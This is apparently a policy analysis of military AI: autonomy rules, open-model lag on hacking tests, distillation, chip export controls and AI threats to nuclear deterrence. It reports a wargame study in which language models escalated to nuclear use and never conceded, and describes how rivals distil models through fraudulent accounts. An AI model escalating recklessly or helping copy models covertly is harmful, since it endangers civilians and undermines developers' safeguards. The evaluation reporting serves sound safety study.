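The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

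The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which can then operate on its own, so nobody has to approve each shot. An officer could lawfully send a drone to search a defined area for an hour and attack any tank it recognised, provided the drone had passed its tests and reviews and the officer followed the law of war.

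Those tests are fairly demanding on paper. The weapon must work against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and must stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Some supervised defensive systems are exempt, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. Under the directive, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these attack only targets "selected by a human operator". A Ukrainian-style drone whose pilot marks the target would count as semi-autonomous.

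The directive covers weapon systems and excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A program that only ranks targets for an officer therefore seems to fall outside the review process, even if the officer approves nearly everything it suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software between sensor and strike as a weapon system. That would close the gap, and the expected number of false alarms is a good reason to do it, but the change would also subject many ordinary planning tools to senior review.

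On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required an update to the rule within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. A Senate committee meanwhile drafted a bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would also bar AI from deciding on the use of nuclear weapons, but does not specify what human judgment would involve.

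### Small models or frontier models

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, think American policy rests on a mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into training it. They call this belief the "LLM mirage", after large language models. In a long war, they argue, the advantage goes to the side that can destroy expensive equipment cheaply. A small model that makes a cheap drone more likely to hit a tank or a radar can shift that balance more than a much larger model that writes reports. An enemy can train the small model on ordinary hardware with a well-chosen set of pictures.

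A rough calculation suggests that training such models takes far less computation than any proposed limit. Suppose a drone's detector uses 30 billion arithmetic operations for each training image and goes through 40 million images, counting repeats. Training then takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. MIRI's draft treaty would start monitoring training at about 8,000 times that amount and ban it at 10²⁴ operations, which is about a million times that amount. Anthropic's proposed rules would begin at about ten million times that amount.

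This is a convincing objection to presenting limits on large models as arms control for drones. It is a weaker objection to the limits themselves, because their designers were mostly worried about hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, where large models are the main concern. Gupta and Reddie, who don't claim that computing power is irrelevant, want the government to define a weapon by intent and demonstrated ability, and to adjust export controls as independent tests reveal what cheap hardware can do. But finding a dangerous ability in a small model doesn't give the government a way to stop others from training similar models. For drones, controls on explosives, motors and finished aircraft might achieve more than any rule about AI.

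Ferguson takes nearly the opposite view of where military power is heading. He argues that no human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so military models in huge data centres will take over the job, and that this will favour the great powers. No country has yet fielded the force he describes. One of the four trends he relies on also supports the other side: chips are becoming cheap enough to put good AI into each drone, which makes drones less dependent on links that an enemy can jam. Data centres are also targets, and Clancy and Naugle (2026) note in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran has already attacked some with drones.

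The case for frontier models is stronger for work behind the front. They can read intelligence reports in bulk, draft alternative plans, and help engineers design weapons and write software, including the guidance software in drones. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian producers now release new versions within weeks as conditions at the front change. If a frontier model halves the time needed to write and test an update, its owner gets better small models sooner. A country without access could still build guided drones, but might fall behind each time the enemy found a new way to confuse them. There is strong public evidence that AI speeds up programming, but little that it produces better campaign plans. If this is right, restricting frontier models would slow a rival's planning and development but do little about the drones it already has.

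### Simulated nuclear crises

Planners who take advice from a language model need to know how it behaves under pressure. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally a random accident replaced the chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

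At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear action, which could be as mild as an alert, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

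GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75% when there was one. In one game, it acted with restraint for 18 turns. Then, near the deadline, it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident escalated them into general war.

Payne concludes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons hardly restrained these models, but the games' design makes this hard to judge. The prompts cast one side's leader as unpredictable, and some told a player that the opportunity might not come again, so part of the recklessness may come from following the prompts. Territory and knockouts decided who won, which made any concession look like losing, and accidents could only make matters worse. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the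 games can't fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. There were no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

The games are poor evidence about what a government would do in a real crisis, and Payne says nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. Their practical lesson is that testers need to try models both with and without a deadline, because a model that seems cautious in an open-ended exercise may give very different advice when told that time is running out. The Pentagon's 30-day target for putting new models into service leaves little time for such testing.

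### Measures of a battlefield advantage

The usual measures of national AI strength are of little help here. Clancy and Naugle propose counting a country's total computing power and its frontier models. Ukraine would score very low on both, despite having one of the most experienced drone forces in the world. The January memorandum calls for figures on how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, how much people use it and its "mission impact". The first two would rise even if the systems made no difference, and the third would be useful only with a definition.

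Drones can be compared by their average cost per hit, which is c/p for a drone that costs c and hits with probability p. Suppose a hand-flown drone costs $500 and hits 15% of the time under jamming, or about $3,300 per hit. Onboard guidance that adds $100 and raises the hit rate to 75% cuts the cost per hit to $800. If the enemy then learns to use smoke and decoys and the hit rate falls to 20%, the cost per hit rises to $3,000, erasing nearly all the gain. The comparison also has to include what the enemy loses with each hit and what it spends on defence. The attacker would have a real advantage if it kept spending much less than the defender for several months while both sides adapted.

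The speed of targeting software means little unless its error rate is also known. An army could measure both by giving two equally skilled teams, only one of which has the software, the same sensor data, including decoys, civilian vehicles and bad weather. It would record how many real targets each team found, how long each took and how many wrong targets each approved. A team that approved ten times as many targets with the same error rate would also approve ten times as many wrong ones.

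Frontier models need a similar trial in exercises where an opposing force fights back. Some headquarters would plan with a frontier model, some with an older or smaller one, and some with neither. Umpires would judge the results without knowing which headquarters had used which model, if any. If the frontier model's users won clearly more often, the military case for controlling access to such models would be much stronger. If the smaller model did about as well, a rival could get most of the benefit from weights anyone can download.

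## How long a lead lasts

How much a rival can do with downloaded weights depends on how far they lag behind the best private models. For hacking, the lag in mid-2026 was roughly four to seven months. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers often use the same systems to measure how far open models trail closed ones and how far China trails the United States. But these two gaps could diverge if an American company published its best weights or Beijing told Chinese companies to stop publishing theirs.

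### How a capability spreads

A rival can build its own model from scratch, knowing that the goal is reachable, but it still needs skilled staff, data, electricity and, above all, chips. Segal reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for AI, and China had 15%. He thinks the leading powers could widen their lead over everyone else if models start to improve themselves.

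By reading published research, rivals can avoid repeating many of the leader's failed experiments. Companies can keep their methods secret, but staff change jobs, and a product on sale shows that something works even if nobody has explained how. As a result, the lead can change quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead within months, and that DeepSeek soon came close again with an update.

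*Distillation*, or training one model on another's outputs, can be faster still. The copier sends a strong model a huge number of tasks, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the strong model to grade the copier's model's attempts. The strong model's developer can slow this down by banning suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning, but these measures also inconvenience honest customers. The surest defence is to give nobody outside the company access to the model.

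A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities, including those that filters keep from ordinary users, but would still need enough chips to run it. To keep up with the next model, the thief would have to steal again or do original research. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) among its new precautions.

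When a developer releases a model openly, others can get it without stealing or imitating it, and only the developer or its government can slow such releases. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing is considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models. The United States would find it difficult to ban the use of those already online, partly because a ban might violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

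### The gap in hacking

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, measures the gap as the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and the release of a closed model with a similar score. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, under AISI's usual token limit. The 18 easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little hacking experience, while the eight hardest normally require a decade of experience.

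GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

Both models did worse on cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network with a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it came out, so its lag there was more than seven months, above AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.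 But a real intrusion resembles a range more than a short task, so the longer lag may be the better guide to what attackers can do.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

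The evidence that the gap is narrowing is fairly thin. The 2026 figure comes from two models, and it overlaps with the 2025 figure. The gap in ability can also change while the lag in months stays the same. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months, a model g months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(g/d). With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means a horizon 1.8 to 2.8 times shorter. If progress sped up to a doubling every three months, the same lag would mean a horizon 2.5 to 5 times shorter.

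The apparent size of the American lead over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, depends heavily on the test. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the lead, and it ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber tests. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. When tested on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, the leading American models built exploits that gave full control for 20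 of them on average, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, only three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its average progress was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It had not yet caught up with the leading models on full exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other work. One plausible reason is that a distilled model can learn only from the answers a stronger model gives, and American developers' filters block many answers about hacking.

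### When an open model might match Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability will appear between January and April 2027. If the gap returns to the 6 to 10 months of 2025, that model will appear between March and July.

Both ranges are consistent with the NCSC's forecast that comparable open models will appear during 2027. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh based this forecast on a lag of 4 to 6 months, according to Help Net Security. That is slightly shorter than AISI's published figure, but the forecast would fail only if the lag grew to about 16 months.

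AISI warns that its result is "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The open models it tested had caught up with closed models from before those jumps. The old lag may continue if the jumps came from methods that are easy to copy, but catching up could take longer if they needed far more computing power. Figueiredo (2026) reported that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put open models perhaps five to seven months behind and was fairly confident that they would match Mythos's hacking ability within months. Counting from April, a lag of that length would have ended between September and November 2026, so testers can already check his forecast against the newest open models.

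### The United States and China

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best public American models. It used a method designed for school exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1, which is a 93% chance of success.

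DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's estimate was longer because it used different tests. It committed to them in advance and included some that were not public, which a developer can't train for. A similar discrepancy appeared with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier, though in hacking it matched one from four months earlier.

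| Source of estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI in 2024, cited in *Beyond the Binary* | Open and closed models, depending on the task | 5 to 22 |
| UK AI Security Institute, using outside data to late 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 to 8 |
| AISI, for most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 |
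| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |

These estimates use different tests, so the table doesn't show a trend. But independent testers mostly put the lag at four months to a year, and the claims of near-parity come from developers' own figures or from rankings of a narrow skill.

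### Copying American models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

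It is harder to tell how much the copying helped. Anthropic argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that chip controls therefore work better than they seem to. Anthropic has long supported such controls and competes with the companies it accuses. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose share was less than 1% of the total. A small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable, but the copying probably doesn't explain most of DeepSeek's progress unless Anthropic failed to detect much of it.

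American companies and officials have since tried to make copying harder. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect it, and that a draft bill would allow sanctions against the copiers. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the director of the White House science office said in July that Moonshot might have run a covert distillation platform and trained models on chips it was not authorised to obtain.

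On 20 November the Republican chairs of that committee and of the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, among the users. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report vague about security risks but persuasive about dependence. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token.

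The chairs also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the programme would include "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, which amounts to authorised distillation. The programme would make American companies less dependent on China, but it could shorten the time before frontier abilities reach everyone else.

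### Chips for sale and chips for rent

American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but for several years those companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers.

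In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against this. Suppliers need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and the four Asian countries, with an exception for some American companies. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that officials had never enforced. The new rule was due to take effect on its official publication, scheduled for 19 November.

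The threshold still allows serious work. If each of 750 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. They would take just over a year to reach 10²⁵, where Anthropic's proposed rules would begin. That is too slow to compete at the frontier but fast enough to improve an existing model or run agents. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a new law that would.

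Such controls slow independent development most. They do less against distillation, which needs fewer chips, and do nothing about model weights that are already online.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer may have had it for months before then. Suppose an open model matches a closed one released five months earlier. If the closed model's developer had used it privately for four months before release, and the open model's developer had waited only one, the real lead was eight months. A Chinese company that held back its best model would make the lead look longer than it was.

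CAISI's May estimate covered only publicly released models, so it left out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already given to selected organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model the company had neither released nor publicly named played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. Outsiders can't include a model like this when they estimate the size of a lead.

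The public gap can still help a company estimate when criminals will have their own equivalent of Astra, but it is a much weaker guide to how far ahead the leading developers are.

### Hard to monopolise, impossible to recall

The short gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that restriction would fail, because no company has kept a given level of hacking ability to itself for long. But a company that stays five months ahead always has the newest abilities, and five months can matter a lot, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy showed. Even with the same weights, someone with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many agents.

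The same short gap means that dangerous abilities soon reach open models, which nobody can withdraw. In September, RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) observed that most documented criminal use of AI had involved closed models, whose developers can ban accounts. By November, the FBI was finding that attackers who used Artex mostly chose DeepSeek's open-weight models. Even an unreliable open model can be useful to a patient attacker, because nobody can stop the attacker from trying again. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones is one in ten, and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, though ten runs are too few to establish that rate.

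The value of a lead in hacking depends on what defenders can do in that time. Four to seven months is long enough to repair software that updates itself, but far too short to replace old industrial equipment. Releasing models in stages therefore helps, but mostly for organisations that can already update quickly. A government can later relax restrictions that prove too tight, but nobody can undo an open release. This is a good reason to delay publishing weights after a large jump in hacking ability, even for people who favour openness in general. But the delay would do little unless Chinese developers observed it too.

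### Whether the gap is closing

The most useful measurement would be the time between the first closed model passing a hard test and the first open model passing it equally often. Two such tests would be finishing The Last Ones in at least six of ten attempts and solving Zero Energy in nearly every run. If an open model does as well as GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy before January 2027, the lag is shrinking. If none has done so by the end of July 2027, the lag will have exceeded 10 months, the top of AISI's range for 2025.

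Testers would need to give every model the same token budget and remove its safeguards. They should also try to improve the open models' performance, as an attacker would. AISI says it made no special effort to do this and probably underestimated those models slightly. Private tests would help to reduce the advantage of models trained to do well on public ones. Developers could tell AISI and CAISI in confidence when they first had each model working, so that the institutes could publish the gap measured from that date as well as from release.

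Researchers could investigate what keeps the gap short by comparing Chinese companies' progress before and after American developers cut off large groups of accounts used to copy their models. If progress slowed mainly in the skills the companies had been copying, distillation accounted for much of that progress, and better detection would lengthen the lead. If progress continued at the same pace, the companies were catching up mostly on their own, and chips would be the more important constraint.

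## Whether a lead could bring lasting dominance

A lead of a few months in AI already matters in hacking, but some strategists fear it could also give the leader what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, the power to dominate every rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the leader be able to keep its position indefinitely. Under either definition, the leader has to turn better AI into power over its rivals before they can catch up, defend themselves or attack.

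Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to lasting dominance among the great powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls that outcome a "strategic monopoly". It also describes a lesser "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could, for example, suddenly wreck a rival's infrastructure while the rival kept its nuclear deterrent. That would be a formidable advantage, but the rival could probably still refuse any demand that threatened its survival.

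### How a short lead could grow

AI agents already write code for the companies that develop AI. Better agents could also suggest changes to the training method, test them and use what worked to build the next model, which would then do the same job faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says the early stages of this cycle, often called an intelligence explosion, are arguably visible now. It cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

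Suppose one country is six months ahead of a rival when AI makes its research five times faster. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. A rival still working at the old pace makes only six months of progress. The lead has then grown from six months to 30, measured at the old pace, and how it changes after that depends on the rival.

| What the rival does | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months |
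|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the old pace | 30 old months | 54 old months |
| Speeds up fivefold after 6 months, on reaching the leader's starting point | 30 old months | 30 old months |
| Speeds up fivefold at the same time as the leader | 6 old months | 6 old months |

If the time horizon for hacking doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated, it grows about 80-fold in thirty months. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued similarly that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Testers have measured a gap of roughly six months between public American and Chinese models.

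The fivefold speed-up is only an illustration, and the leader would need enough chips to achieve it. A company can copy an AI researcher cheaply, but each copy needs hardware to test its ideas, and a thousand agents sharing enough chips for a hundred would spend much of their time waiting. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) treat it as an open question whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power would make discoveries decisively faster. Each round of improvement might also yield less than the one before, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a key uncertainty in *Against racing to AGI*.

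Turning better AI into weapons also takes experiments and factories. Militaries have to flight-test a missile before they can rely on it, and a submarine detector has to work in different seas and seasons. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop and produce, half for design and half for testing and production. If AI makes the design work ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon still takes five and a half years. Robots and better simulations might shorten testing and production too, but the first factories to use them would take time to build.

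The last row of the table weakens the acceleration argument most. A rival that speeds up at the same time stays behind by six months of progress at the old pace, which it can now cover in about five weeks. It might speed up by buying access to the leader's models, copying them or stealing the method. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI could plausibly dominate a country that has only today's models without dominating one whose models are only slightly behind. A decisive lead therefore requires a large speed-up that the leader keeps to itself.

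### Submarines, launchers and command networks

A country has a *second-strike capability* if enough of its nuclear forces would survive a first attack to retaliate with devastating effect. The United States relies on submarines, bombers and missiles in hardened silos. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article and an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether AI could defeat such forces. An attacker could do so by destroying all the weapons at once, cutting the networks that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the victim launched.

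Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies rely mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, and it could steer underwater drones that follow a submarine once it is found. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that dense constellations of radar and laser satellites could expose submarines at scale. A navy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, and Russia and China could keep their submarines close to home. The attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

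Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick concluded that missile submarines would probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. Navies would then face a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol.

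AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. Vision models already search military images for vehicles, and states have plenty of pictures of launchers to train them on, including some from parades. If AI narrowed the area where a launcher could be, the attacker would also need fewer warheads to destroy it. The defender can hang netting over roads, use decoy trucks and drive the launchers faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

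AI might help an attacker most by hacking nuclear command networks. It could disable early-warning systems or delay a launch order while the attacker hunted for the remaining launchers. Models' recent success on simulated company networks makes this a reasonable worry, but nuclear networks are probably among the best protected anywhere. The intruder would have to stay hidden for a long time and could not test its malware on the real network without risking war. Even a successful hack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter of instructions from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead.

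### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers, and an attacker independently destroys each one with probability p. On average, 200(1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
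| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that achieved the extraordinary improvement from a 90% to a 99% chance of success against each target would still probably face retaliation. If it also had to sink four submarines, with a 95% chance of sinking each, its chance of complete success would fall from 82% to 67%.

One mistake in the attacker's software could hide many launchers at once, so their fates would not be independent. Suppose the software detects every disguised launcher 95 times in 100, and the other five times a new kind of netting hides 40 of them. The attacker still destroys 99% of launchers on average, and its chance of complete success rises from 13% to 95%. But when it fails, 40 launchers survive instead of two or three. A president would have to judge whether the software had missed launchers under the netting, and nobody could test this by rehearsing the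 strike.

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and interceptors stop 90% of the missiles, destroying 99% of the launchers lets through no more missiles than destroying 99.9% without defence. Stopping 90% of a large salvo is far beyond present systems. They would have less than 30 minutes to tell warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound from cheap decoys and intercept them. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear torpedoes or smuggled bombs.

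Pimpale thinks AI could change this by making interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles has the advantage. An interceptor that cost $100,000 would give the defender the advantage. That would require a hundredfold price cut, but he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

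Even that may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend roughly half to two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold. He argues that they could fall further, because much of the remaining cost is also desk work, such as quality control, and components would get cheaper too. That is plausible, but the forecast then depends on AI transforming manufacturing as well as design.

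Researchers working with the RAND Corporation have argued both sides. According to Government Executive (2018), a RAND report warned that even a modest improvement in tracking enemy missiles might badly undermine a state's sense of security. RAND's Edward Geist, whom Lalwani cites, argues that AI can help the side that is hiding by improving its deceptions. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat tracking methods even if the attacker had superintelligence (Perry World House and RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025).

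### Whether a leader would take the risk

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs complete success. Most academics hold that losing even a few cities would be intolerable, so the exact number of surviving missiles matters little. But American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a country able to limit the damage can make more credible threats. If the policymakers are right, AI could give the leading country bargaining power well before it could count on 99.9% success.

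Judging by past cases, leading countries don't easily turn such power into obedience. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and didn't use them to dominate the Soviet Union. Together with South Korea, it has about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet it can't make North Korea give up what its rulers care about most. These cases are reassuring about gradual change but less relevant to a leader that could disarm its rival with very accurate, low-yield weapons. Pimpale thinks such weapons could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

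Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that much depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than other states can adapt. A huge interceptor programme would be visible for years, and rivals could respond by building more missiles. But a sudden improvement in software that analyses existing satellite data could expose a rival's launchers before the rival knew anything had changed. This seems the most plausible way for a short AI lead to threaten a nuclear deterrent. The rival would still have its submarines, and could later restore its security by changing how it hid its launchers.

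States may also react dangerously to an advantage that doesn't exist. A government that fears losing its missiles can put them on higher alert, let junior commanders launch them or move them around faster, and each step makes an accident more likely. Lasting dominance over a nuclear power looks unlikely unless AI progress is both very fast and very uneven, but a crisis caused by fear of such dominance seems much more plausible.

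### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect nuclear powers to deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Rivals would have reason to act because a state that controlled a superintelligence could dominate them, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. The sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre.

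They think this already describes the relationship between the AI powers. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to each step, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. To show that governments do consider crippling a rival's programme, they cite the United States, which seriously thought about doing this to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't go ahead, so the example also shows a great power tolerating a rise that it feared.

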